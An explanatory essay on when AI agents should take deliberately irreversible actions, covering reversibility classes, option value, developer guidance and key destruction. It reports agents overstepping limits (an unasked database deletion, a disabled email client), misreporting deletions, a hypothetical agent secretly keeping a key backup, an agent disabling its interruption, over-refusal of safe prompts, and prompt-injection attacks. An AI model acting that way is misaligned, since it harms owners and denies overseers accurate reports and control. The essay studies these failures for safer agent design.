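# When an aligned AI should deliberately take irreversible actions

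## What makes an action irreversible, and why some tasks require it

An AI agent is a program, usually a large language model connected to tools, that plans and carries out actions over many steps. It may edit files, send messages, run commands or move money. Developers generally want agents to prefer actions that people can undo, and to ask before taking irreversible ones. That preference is sensible for most work, but it goes wrong on a smaller set of tasks, such as destroying a cryptographic key or erasing a person's data, that succeed only if nobody can recover what the agent removed.

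In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, without being asked to. The deletion took about nine seconds, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Suppose another company asks an agent to erase a retired encryption key so that the old customer files encrypted with it become permanently unreadable. The agent saves a copy in a backup folder in case somebody needs it later, deletes the original and reports the job done. The company now believes nobody can read the files, but anyone who finds the folder can read all of them. A strict preference for reversible actions would have stopped the coding agent, but it would also lead the second agent to keep its copy of the key.

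The case of the key is invented, but similar things have happened. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands on their own machines. One agent, under pressure to keep a secret confidential, had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email client without properly verifying that the secret was gone. Other agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. The missing tool explains the email case better than reluctance to delete does, but a person who relies on the agent's report is equally exposed either way.

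### Undone by whom, with what, by when and at what cost

An action is irreversible if the people concerned cannot undo its effects with the means and permissions they have, or if undoing them would be prohibitively burdensome. Requiring that undoing them be impossible would be too strict a test. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how language-model agents execute tasks, uses a similar definition, under which an action is irreversible if no compensating action exists or if compensation is too burdensome. It also separates the agent's context, the text it has accumulated while working, from the changes it has made in the world. A developer can always cut the context back to an earlier point and so erase the agent's record of sending an email, but the recipient will still have the email.

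The word "irreversible" is hard to define precisely. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, since time runs one way. Yet enough money and patience can reverse a surprising amount. OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives the example of a primary forest that farmers clear for crops. A secondary forest may one day grow there and look much the same, but with a different ecology. The handbook refers to "many gradations of irreversibility", and for agents, how reversible an action is depends heavily on who is trying to undo it.

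The deletion of PocketOS's database was irreversible for the agent and for PocketOS, but Railway, the company that hosted the database, reversed it after some 30 hours of disruption. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its web dashboard. The agent had sent its command through the API, the interface that programs use, where the same deletion ran at once with no undo, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's own blog. That month a Railway employee told another customer, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that a deletion of this sort was immediate and permanent. PocketOS's founder also understood at first that the data was unrecoverable. Railway then restored it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).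 In another case, in July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data, as the Russian journalist Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, turn this dependence into a definition. They judge an action by what the principal behind it can restore with the authority and recovery tools that principal already has. (A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf and authority an agent acts.) Exact restoration, on their account, has three requirements:

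- Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, either in an accessible version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The principal must already have the power to put that state back alone, with no help from anyone else.
- No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

PocketOS did not meet the middle requirement because it needed Railway's help. No disclosure can meet the requirement about outsiders, because readers keep what they learned from a public post even after a company takes it down.

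When an action can't be exactly undone, it may still be possible to compensate for its effect. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives examples. A user can fully reverse ticking a checkbox on an unsubmitted form. A notification sent by mistake can't be unsent, but a cancellation message can compensate for it. Neither remedy works for a completed financial settlement or the deletion of an account's archives.

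Even with a perfect backup, undoing an action becomes riskier with delay, because restoring the old state can erase work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi let a second person change a file after an agent had edited it, then restored the agent's starting copy. The restoration worked, but it erased the second person's changes. The same thing happened in a small database, where removing a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added, and left the database looking exactly as it had at the start.

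### Why developers want agents that can be corrected

An agent may have several principals at once. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts itself, the operators who build products on its API, and end users among Claude's principals. An agent is aligned when it reliably does what its principals intend, within limits they would accept, and does not pursue some other goal it picked up in training. Even an aligned agent needs a bias towards reversible actions, because good aims don't prevent misunderstandings.

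Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, observe that a reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, whereas an agent's wrong answer changes somebody's records. They cite a failure catalogued by Microsoft's AI Red Team, in which a user asks an agent to "get rid of" a particular record and the agent deletes the whole database table. Their own example is a manager who tells a payroll agent to give Sarah a bonus, without saying which Sarah or how much. If the agent chooses the recipient and the amount itself, it has made a decision that no human made. Even an agent that understands a request perfectly may lack approval for the binding step it is about to take.

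Telling the user about an ambiguity after acting is a poor substitute for asking first. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that matched more than one item. In one condition with an irreversible action, the model Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after the cancellation had gone through. If the agent cancelled the wrong item, that message helps a user who can reinstate it, but other users only learn what went wrong.

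The agent's values may also be wrong, perhaps in ways that no test has yet exposed. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, asks Claude to be helpful while avoiding unsafe actions and to give broad safety priority over its own ethics. The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes the passage that explains this priority: Anthropic worries that its efforts to give Claude good enough values will fail. A habit of taking reversible steps helps address that worry because it limits how much an agent with subtly bad values can do before somebody notices, and it leaves the damage repairable.

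Noticing a problem helps only if people can also intervene, and researchers were working on this well before language-model agents existed. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grid worlds, each designed to expose one kind of unsafe behaviour. In one of them, the agent must pass through a cell where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted and halted for the rest of the episode. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a detour over a button, and an agent that maximises its reward does so. The paper's goal is an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption.

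Another of their worlds tests side effects, "especially those that are irreversible or difficult to reverse". The agent earns its reward for reaching a goal, but a box blocks its way. If it takes the short route, it pushes the box into a spot where the box can't be moved back. If it takes a longer route, it pushes the box sideways and could still return it. The box's position doesn't affect the reward. Leike and colleagues suggested discouraging irreversible moves directly, an early version of what is now called a reversibility penalty, which is subtracted from an agent's reward when the agent makes states or goals unreachable. However, their scoring can rank an agent that does nothing below one that reaches the goal unsafely, so they did not treat inaction as the ideal.

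### Option value

In economics, option value is the value of keeping a choice open because one may learn more before making it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, developed the idea independently. Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces each uncertain future benefit with its average will choose the irreversible course too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk. The term appears in the title of another of Henry's 1974 papers, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

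Arrow and Fisher (1974) used the term "quasi-option value" because environmental economists already used "option value" for a quantity that depends on risk aversion and can be negative. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, looks back on the two terms and drops the "quasi". He stresses that the value in the 1974 concept does not depend on risk aversion and is never negative.

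The OECD handbook explains this with the example of a forest that could be cleared for crops. The value of the crops is certain, but the value of the forest is not, because it might hold useful genetic information that nobody has looked for yet. A planner who waits can find out what the forest is worth and then decide whether to clear it, while clearing it today removes that choice. Comparing only "clear now" with "preserve forever" leaves out the option of waiting, and so makes clearing look better than it is.

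Waiting helps an agent only under certain conditions. According to the OECD handbook, delay gains nothing if nobody will learn anything in the meantime. Delay can also do permanent damage. A government that postpones climate measures avoids spending money it cannot recover, but the warming it allows may be just as hard to reverse. A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, finds that the bias against irreversible decisions holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails for decision makers who are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. Irreversibility is therefore a reason against taking an action, but the benefits sometimes outweigh it.

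### Tasks that fail if anyone can go back

A forest stays the same whether or not a planner might still clear it, but people may get hold of an option that its owner meant never to use, or change their own plans because the option exists. Some tasks therefore have required irreversibility, meaning that they fail if anyone can later undo their effect. There are five main kinds of these tasks.

- In key destruction, an agent destroys every copy of a cryptographic key, so that the data it protected becomes unreadable to everyone, the owner included.
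- In a deletion request, a person asks an organisation to erase their data, and the organisation must remove it from its records, and sometimes remove its influence from a trained AI model, so that nobody can recover it.
- In a commitment, a party gives a promise or a threat that others will believe only if going back on it would be impossible or very expensive.
- In precommitment, a party to a negotiation binds itself before the bargaining begins, for instance by fixing the worst offer it will accept, and gains nothing if it can quietly drop the restriction later.
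- In disarmament, a state or other armed party gives up weapons in a way that makes rearming slow and costly, because rivals have little reason to reciprocate if the weapons can come back out of storage next week.

In each of these cases, somebody gains because the agent, its principal or a later successor cannot go back. The beneficiary is often someone other than the party that gives up the option. The customer benefits when the company can no longer read old files, and a state is safer when a rival neighbour cannot quickly rebuild its arsenal. The party that gives up the option may also benefit indirectly if others respond by treating it better, as when a lender offers better terms to a borrower who cannot walk away.

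Economists call such a restriction a credible commitment, which is a limit on one's own future choices that others have good reason to believe will hold. The forest argument does not apply here. In Arrow and Fisher's setting, an open option cannot hurt because the decision maker can always decline to use it. But the lender cannot inspect the borrower's intentions, so it has to allow for the chance that the borrower will use the option. It does not help much if the agent making the promise is aligned and sincere, because outsiders may be unable to check its sincerity, and a new owner, a new government or a retrained model may be in charge next year.

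Legitimate requests of this kind are easy to mistake for sabotage. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point to earlier research in which models refused clearly safe prompts because they superficially resembled unsafe ones. For example, instructions for retiring a cryptographic key could reasonably say "Destroy all copies and leave no backup," which also sounds like an attack.

When a task requires irreversibility, the burden of proof about recovery also reverses. A careful designer guarding against accidents thinks of the owner who will want the data back, and assumes that recovery will fail until somebody has shown that it works. Waghmare and Sufi follow this logic in their system, which places any action it does not recognise in the most irreversible class. But if the task is to make something unrecoverable, the designer has to consider whoever has the strongest motive and the best means to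 restore it, and assume that recovery will succeed until somebody has shown that it cannot. For example, Railway keeps off-site disaster backups whether or not a customer has asked for any. These help a company in PocketOS's position, but would have left a hidden copy of the data if the customer had wanted it gone.

Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since extended its 48-hour undo window to deletions through the API. A grace period like this lets customers reverse most mistaken deletions and still allows permanent erasure for those who want it, provided that the window closes and the backups expire too.

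## Deciding whether an irreversible action is right

When somebody asks an agent to do something that may be permanent, the agent can work through six questions in order:

1. Can the people concerned undo the effect? If they can, and the task doesn't require permanence, the agent may act and report what it did.
2. Does the task fail if they can undo it? If it doesn't, the agent should look for a reversible way to do the job.
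3. Has someone with authority over everything affected asked for the action? If not, the agent should stop and ask.
4. Has the agent identified the target exactly? If not, it should keep checking, using only actions that change nothing.
5. Would a delay, an escrow or a narrower act serve as well? If so, the agent should propose it.
6. Does anyone else hold a claim on what the action would destroy? If so, the agent should take the conflict to its principal.

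An agent that gets through all six questions should carry out the action completely and keep no copy. The order matters because some answers depend on earlier ones. The agent can't tell who else has a claim on something until it knows exactly what that thing is, and it has no reason to work out the value of delaying an action that nobody authorised.

### Can the people concerned undo it?

An agent may have permission to use a tool without knowing whether anyone could repair a mistake made with it. Waghmare and Sufi built a five-class classification to supply that information, and their tests of particular tools provide an example of each class.

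| Class | What the principal can recover | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act | Reading rows from a database |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Saving a change in Git, a version-control system |
| R2, compensable | An acceptable equivalent, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or draw on a budget approved in advance | Creating a database table |
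| R3, hard to recover | Something, but only with another person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Clearing the changes that Git has lined up for saving |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing, and no compensation is possible | Never act without explicit authorisation | Running a command that can overwrite database rows |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets all three requirements for exact restoration. If an action has several effects, the worst one determines its class.

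Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. They placed 333 tools in R0, 115 in R4, and 88 in the three classes between. Developers can attach hints to such tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive", and an agent could rely on those hints instead. Of the 481 tools that could be compared, 118 had hints that led to a different class from the one Waghmare and Sufi assigned. Ten tools that they considered irreversible had hints that put them in the harmless R0 class. No combination of hints could express R2.

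These labels are drafts, and the check on them was weak. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving AI-proposed ratings, and classified 148 of them. Only 75 of those 148 classifications matched the registry, while 67 were higher. Some of the gap comes from unsettled questions of scope, such as whether to count a notification sent as a by-product of a change. Two careful people could therefore put the same tool in different classes.

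The class can also depend on circumstances that you can't tell from the tool's name. Git's documented way of undoing a saved change worked in ordinary cases, but when the user was halfway through merging two versions, it lost Git's record of the merge. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered text from a rich-text editor.

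To see what difference the classes would make in practice, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The runs came from two existing benchmarks. One of them, AgentDojo, tests whether instructions planted in an agent's data can hijack it. For each run they counted the points at which a given rule would have paused the agent and asked a person for approval. They compared three rules:

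- A high-severity rule pauses only for actions that look especially serious.
- A read/write rule pauses whenever the agent is about to change something.
- A session guard uses the reversibility classes and also keeps track of what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every action that could send information out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

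The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of these Waghmare and Sufi could connect the success to a particular action.

| Rule | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 benign runs | Successful benign runs with no request, out of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Read/write | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |

The session guard caught 11 more attacks than the read/write rule and added only nine approval requests. However, all 11 depend on the choice to treat fetching a web page as a possible leak, since the agent can put private data in the address it visits. When Waghmare and Sufi treated fetching as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18 attacks, the same number as the read/write rule.

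Both rules also ask for approval very often. The session guard would have interrupted about 85% of the benign runs that had succeeded. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions can teach them to confirm everything automatically. A person with that habit may approve an irreversible mistake, such as destroying the wrong key.

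Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that nobody knows what the agents or their users would have done after a pause, because the runs had already happened. They also note that the replay covers one model and that the 29 attacks are a selected subset. They do not claim that the labels are accurate across the registry or that the system reduces harm in real use. But they do show that an agent's developer can write down assumptions about recovery and test them, and that some of those assumptions turn out to be false.

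### Does the task fail if they can?

An R4 label is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make the action wrong. Waghmare and Sufi allow R4 actions when somebody explicitly authorises them, and a company retiring a key wants an R4 result. The label doesn't prove that the company got that result, though, because R4 is also the default for unrecognised tools. A deletion command may carry the label even if the hosting company could restore everything.

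The wording of a request often doesn't show whether the task requires an irreversible action. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help cleaning up an inbox, including deleting old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to archive the emails instead, so that the user can recover them, and asks whether that is all right. This is sensible because archiving would also give the user a tidy inbox. But if another user also asks an agent to delete messages, and a violent former partner might find them, archiving would leave that user in danger.

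An agent can usually tell these cases apart by asking who would be worse off if a copy survived. If the user, a customer or someone relying on a promise would be, the task probably has to be irreversible. Archiving an advertisement, by contrast, harms nobody. Anthropic asks Claude to consider the deeper goal behind a request as well as its literal content, and to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

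The assistant in OpenAI's example also tells the user about the substitution before making it, so a user who needs the emails gone can say so. The agent that kept a copy of the retired key did not tell the company, so the company had no chance to object.

### Authority and the exact target

The person requesting an irreversible action must have authority over everything it will affect, which can be more than the thing they name. An engineer may be responsible for an encryption key but not for the customer files that become unreadable without it. In the PocketOS case, nobody had asked the agent to take the irreversible action.

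An agent also has to consider where an instruction came from. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, text that a model finds in web pages, documents or tool outputs has no authority of its own. In one example, a user tells the model to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, but an attacker has edited the page to include directions to turn off two-factor authentication. The model should question those directions even though the user pointed it to the page. A planted instruction to destroy a key and its backups could look just as official.

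OpenAI's remedy is an agreed scope of autonomy, which sets out what the agent may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. The agent must stay within that scope even if going outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. That rule forbids deleting a database that nobody mentioned. It also forbids keeping a secret backup of a key that the user asked the agent to destroy, since the user didn't approve the backup, even if the agent thinks it would help them.

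Authority over one target doesn't extend to another that resembles it. The agent in Antipov's report destroyed a live database by mistake, and permission to wipe a test database would not have covered that. An agent should therefore identify its target by something unique, such as a key's identifier, and list everything that depends on it. It can often get this list from a dry run, which shows what a command would remove without removing anything. A dry run is especially useful when the removal must be irreversible because, unlike a backup, it leaves no extra copy behind.

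### Would a delay, an escrow or a narrower act serve as well?

Suppose a company has a retired key, and the risk of theft costs the company an expected $100,000 a year. There is a 1% chance that the company still needs the key, in which case destroying it would cost $2 million. The company could destroy the key today, or it could first spend a week making an inventory of its systems, which would catch 90% of the cases in which the key is still needed.

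Destroying the key today has an expected cost of 1% of 2 million dollars, or 20,000 dollars. The inventory cuts that to 2,000 dollars but exposes the company to another week of theft risk, which adds 100,000 dollars divided by 52, or about 1,900 dollars. The table shows these options and two others, one of which assumes that a second week of inventory would catch 90% of what the first missed.

| Choice | Theft risk (dollars) | Expected loss if the key is still needed (dollars) | Total (dollars) |
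|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy today | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Inventory for one week, then destroy | 1,923 | 2,000 | 3,923 |
| Inventory for two weeks, then destroy | 3,846 | 200 | 4,046 |
| Keep the key for a year | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

The company should wait a week and then destroy the key. A second week would cost slightly more than it saves. Keeping the key "just in case" is by far the worst choice. After about ten weeks, the added expected loss from theft exceeds the entire 20,000 dollars the company was trying to save.

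The 1% is a guess, but the answer doesn't depend much on it. The week's inventory is worth doing as long as the chance that the company still needs the key is above roughly one in a thousand. The 90% matters more, because if nobody carries out the inventory, the company bears another week of risk and learns nothing. The calculation leaves out the staff time the inventory takes, and it assumes the company could survive losing 2 million dollars. If losing the data would bankrupt the company, it should give the 1% more weight.

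The general comparison has three terms. Let B be the gain from being unable to go back, V the option value lost, and E the expected cost of errors that waiting would not reveal. An irreversible action is worth taking when

B > V + E.

If the alternative to destroying the key today is keeping it for a year, B is 100,000 dollars, V is the 18,000 dollars that the inventory would save, and E is the 2,000 dollars of risk that the inventory would miss. Destroying it today is better. But if the alternative is destroying it next week, B is only one week of theft risk, about 1,900 dollars, while V is still 18,000. E doesn't count in this comparison because the company runs the same remaining risk whenever it destroys the key. Destroying it next week is therefore the best option. An agent will miss that option if it only compares "destroy now" with "keep", or only asks whether destruction is justified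 in the end.

Waiting can sometimes lose the benefit of an irreversible action. If an intruder is already inside the company's network, the expected loss from theft during a week's wait could easily exceed the 18,000 dollars that the inventory saves, and the company should destroy the key at once. Commitments can have deadlines too. A supplier might offer a binding guarantee to win over a buyer who will choose tonight. Signing it next week would be too late, and letting the supplier's overseers cancel it in the meantime would weaken it.

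Escrow means handing something to a third party who will return it only under agreed conditions. It could suit a company that wants to stop its own staff from using an encryption key but may have to produce old records for a court. It doesn't work if the company promised its customers that nobody could ever read their files, since the third party's copy breaks that promise.

A narrower action destroys only what the task requires. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent with no tool for deleting an email disabled its whole email client, a much broader action than it needed. It could have told its owner about the missing tool and asked the owner to delete the email. Where the system allows it, an agent can also disable a key for a few days before destroying it, so that anything still depending on the key fails while the company can still re-enable the key.

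### Who else has a claim?

Even a properly authorised action can destroy something that other people have a right to. Destroying an encryption key, for example, could make it impossible to read files that customers need for a tax return or that a court has ordered the company to preserve. Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to the interests of third parties, even though Claude doesn't act on their instructions. OpenAI likewise asks its models to favour approaches that cause little disruption to people other than the user.

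Wanting to keep something does not by itself give someone a claim to it. A thief who copied a company's files would rather keep them, but that gives the company no reason to leave them readable. Someone can also have a claim to have something destroyed, as when a customer has asked a company to erase their data and an analyst there would like to keep it. When two genuine claims conflict, the agent usually has neither the information nor the authority to decide between them, so it should tell its principal about both and take no irreversible step in the meantime.

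### What developers ask of their models

Developers' guidance gives an agent reasons both to hold back and to go ahead. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules. It asks Claude to respect an operator's right to make reasonable product decisions without explaining them, and a user's right to decide matters within their own life. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it can object but should then try to fix it the user's way. Anthropic adds that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", because excessive caution has real downsides. Retiring a key is the sort of decision a company is entitled to make, so these passages favour going ahead.

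Anthropic also writes in the constitution that humanity needs to "avoid irrecoverable mistakes", but this refers to mistakes in the whole transition to powerful AI. Losing one company's old files is not on that scale. Anthropic's demand that Claude not undermine human oversight is more relevant. If the right person tells Claude to stop, it should stop, but stopping an irreversible action is only useful before the last step. It would make sense for an agent to report that it is ready just before that step, when somebody can still intervene.

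Anthropic's account of when rules are better than judgement arguably supports a fixed procedure here. Anthropic recommends clear rules where errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical, and where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. Irreversible actions often meet both conditions. An attacker has a strong incentive to disguise a destructive command as routine maintenance, and if the model judges each case afresh, the attacker can try to argue it into complying.

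OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* was more specific, requiring models to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to prefer methods that are easy to reverse when possible. Before an irreversible step, a model might back up the current state, carry out a dry run, document what it does and make its work easy for others to monitor. When the task is to delete a retired key, the last three precautions help, but a backup defeats the purpose. OpenAI listed these precautions as options, so a model could skip the backup. However, the passage contained no exception for tasks that require irreversibility, so the model had to work out for itself when one applied.

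The rule also had root authority, the highest level in the document, so neither users nor developers could override it. When two root rules conflicted, the model was supposed to do nothing. A cautious model could have concluded that the duty to follow instructions conflicted with the duty to avoid irreversible effects, and left the key alone.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the revision moved the rule on side effects from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. He regrets the change, though he reports that the AI model Opus found no practical difference, given what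 users could already do.

In theory, the change is an improvement for tasks that require irreversible actions. A user who writes "destroy every copy and keep no backup" has clearly overridden the default precaution. But a careless user, or an attacker who has taken over a user's account, can override it in the same way. The model therefore has to be more careful about who is asking and what they have authority over.

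Mowshowitz also quotes a new passage about regret. A model may point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Similarly, an agent that expects the company to change its mind about the key can say so before acting, but that expectation does not justify keeping a copy.

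Both companies' guidance supports carrying out a legitimate irreversible request, mainly by telling models to respect people's decisions, but it is less helpful in difficult cases. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the revised document is that in many of its new examples, several independent reasons support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when reasons conflict. A more useful example would have the same user make two similar requests, one where an archive is the right substitute and one where it would betray the user.

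### Decisions that evidence will not correct

The inventory helps because the company can find out whether any system still needs the key, and so whether it was about to make a mistake. Some other irreversible decisions depend on philosophical views that no observation can confirm or correct, and it is much less clear what waiting would achieve in those cases.

The standard examples come from acausal trade, a proposed form of cooperation between agents that never communicate. Each does something the other would want because it expects the other, reasoning in a similar way, to do the same. Suppose a very capable AI is considering a permanent policy towards such agents. Whether the policy would be a catastrophic mistake depends on which theory of rational choice is correct and on how the AI should form beliefs about agents it will never meet. If the AI defends its way of forming beliefs by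 pointing to past success, it relies on its own principles of reasoning to judge what counts as success and what that success implies about a situation unlike any it has faced.

AIs could try to become wiser before they do anything irreversible in unfamiliar territory, but an AI has to start from some view about what wisdom is. People can check whether it writes working code or predicts the weather, but success at those tasks doesn't show that it starts from philosophical attitudes they would accept on reflection. Its starting attitudes will shape how it and its successors reflect. For example, an AI might commit itself to do whatever a maximally wise version of its present self would want, and define "wise" in terms of the theory of probability it currently accepts. If it later rejects that theory, the commitment still binds it to the old one.

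This argument implies that people should think about at least some of these questions before handing them over to AIs, but it doesn't follow that people should settle them. If evidence can't correct an AI's philosophical errors, it can't correct its developers' errors either, and permanently building a disputed theory into an AI would itself be an irreversible decision. Philosophers disagree about most of these questions, and many of the decisions that depend on them aren't urgent. When waiting does little harm, there is a strong case for keeping options open.

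But leaving the questions entirely to AIs isn't neutral, because training will give a model some attitudes whether or not anyone chose them. People also can't simply rely on an AI that seems to have better judgement than they do. *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* raises the possibility of a period when AIs have better intuitions than humans about important new topics, but not so much better that people would want to trust judgements they can't inspect. During that period, an agent that recommends an irreversible step on philosophical grounds should explain its reasons in a form people can examine, and wait if it can't.

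An agent will sometimes lose ground to competitors if it waits. Comparing B with V and E then helps little, because no one can defend an estimate of E when people disagree about what would count as an error. It is usually better for the agent to bind itself only on the immediate matter and leave the underlying theory open to revision, although someone must still decide in advance which revisions will count as improvements.

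## Destroying cryptographic keys

Destroying a cryptographic key has the most settled procedure of all the tasks that require irreversibility. A key is a number that an algorithm uses to encrypt, decrypt or sign data. In symmetric encryption, one secret key both encrypts and decrypts. Public-key systems such as RSA use a public key, which anyone may hold, and a private key, which only the owner should hold. Other people use the public key to encrypt messages that only the owner can decrypt. The owner can also sign a file with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

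Many keys are only 32 bytes long, so a person or program can copy one instantly without leaving a trace. Most of the work in destroying a key is finding any copies.

### What destroying a key achieves

A software company signs its updates so that customers' machines will accept them. After it retires a signing key, a thief who got hold of a leftover copy could sign malware that those machines would treat as genuine. The company loses nothing by destroying the private key, because the public key still verifies old updates. If a thief may already have a copy, destroying the company's own is not enough, and the company has to revoke the key by telling everyone to stop trusting it.

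Destroying every copy of a key in effect erases the data it encrypted, a method called cryptographic erase. The US standards agency NIST covers it in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which became final in September 2025. In their July draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard noted that cryptographic erase typically takes a fraction of a second and may be the only workable method for cloud storage, where customers can't reach the physical disks. They advised against it if anyone might have stored sensitive data on the device before turning encryption on. According to *nist 800 88 r2 media sanitization guidelines*, a summary by the erasure-software vendor BitRaser, the final version counts cryptographic erase among the techniques that make recovering data infeasible.

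Forward secrecy applies the same idea to conversations. Two computers agree on a temporary key, use it for one session and discard it. An eavesdropper who records the session and steals the computers' long-term keys a year later still can't decrypt the recording.

Some proof systems also depend on destroying a secret. These systems let one party convince others that a statement is true without revealing why. To set one up, somebody has to compute public parameters from a secret number. The number isn't needed afterwards, and anyone who keeps it can forge proofs.

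Different keys therefore need different treatment. The table shows some of the rules that *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) proposes. It is a draft of the sixth revision of NIST's guidance, and the fifth revision stays in force until NIST completes the sixth.

| Key | When to destroy it | May the owner archive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private signing key | At the end of its authorised period of use | No |
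| Temporary private key for agreeing on a session key | Immediately after use | No |
| Symmetric key for stored data | When the period for reading the data ends, or nobody needs the key | Yes, while anyone needs to decrypt the data |
| Key that encrypts other keys | When the period for using it ends, or nobody needs it | Yes, while anyone needs those other keys |
| Public key for checking signatures | When nobody needs it | Yes, while anyone needs to check old signatures |

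Barker and Barker's draft is inconsistent about forward secrecy. Newer quantum-resistant systems set up a session with a temporary "decapsulation" key. The draft recommends destroying this key immediately after use, but its archiving rules allow the owner to keep it. An agent that kept the key under those rules could leave recorded sessions readable.

### What depends on the key

Suppose a company has decided to destroy the key to its old customer files, and an agent has to do it. The agent first lists everything the key protects. Barker and Barker require organisations to keep an inventory of long-term keys, and suggest that it show each key's owner, algorithm, use and expiry date. Unless the inventory also serves as a backup, it must refer to each key by an identifier and leave out the secret key.

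The list of what depends on a key has to include indirect dependencies. A key may encrypt 400 other keys, each of which encrypts a folder, so destroying the first key makes all 400 folders unreadable. Usage logs help the agent find such dependencies, but a key that only the annual audit uses can look abandoned for eleven months.

The agent then migrates the files that must survive by decrypting them with the old key and encrypting them again with a new one. It should disable the old key and check that the migrated files still open. Migrating everything "to be safe" would preserve files the company wants to lose, so somebody has to specify which files to keep and which to destroy.

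### Finding every copy

Copies of a key can be stored in backups, configuration files, the memory of running programs, and hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that store keys and use them internally. An escrow agent may hold another. The key can also be recovered from other data, such as a seed that software can use to regenerate it or an encrypted copy whose decryption key still exists.

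Copies are much easier to find if people record each one when they make it, as Barker and Barker recommend. Barker and Barker also require destruction to remove all traces of the key, so that nobody can recover it by physical or electronic means. Ordinary deletion may not achieve this. Flash drives, for instance, contain spare cells that normal write commands can't reach, so overwriting a file can leave an older version behind.

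An agent searching for copies of a key can create new ones. If it opens a configuration file that contains the key, the key enters its context, and perhaps also its logs and the systems of the company that runs the model. The agent should therefore refer to the key by its identifier and have permission to request the key's deletion, but never see the key itself.

Small risks at each location add up. Suppose the company knows of 12 places where copies existed, and each has an independent 1% chance of still holding one. The chance that at least one copy survives is

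1 − 0.99¹² = 11.4%.

To bring that total below 1%, the company would need to reduce the risk at each location to about 1 in 1,200. Halving the locations to six would reduce the total to 5.9%, which is a good reason to limit copies from the start. The locations may not be independent, since one badly configured backup system could affect several, but with a 1% risk at each of 12 locations, the total can't exceed 12%.

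An unlisted location could matter far more. If there is also a 10% chance that a copy exists somewhere nobody thought to look, the overall chance of a surviving copy rises to 20%. Cleaning the 12 known locations more thoroughly would not reduce that 10% chance.

### Approval, waiting and destruction

At least two people should approve the destruction, because one person can misread an identifier and an attacker can take over one account. Both need to see exactly which key will be destroyed, the list of what depends on it and the results of the migration test, since a second approver who trusts a colleague's check adds very little protection.

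The large cloud key services then impose a waiting period during which an authorised person can still cancel.

| Service | Shortest wait | Longest wait | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's AWS Key Management Service | 7 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Google Cloud Key Management Service | 24 hours | 120 days | 30 days |
| Microsoft's Azure Key Vault | 7 days | 90 days | 90 days |

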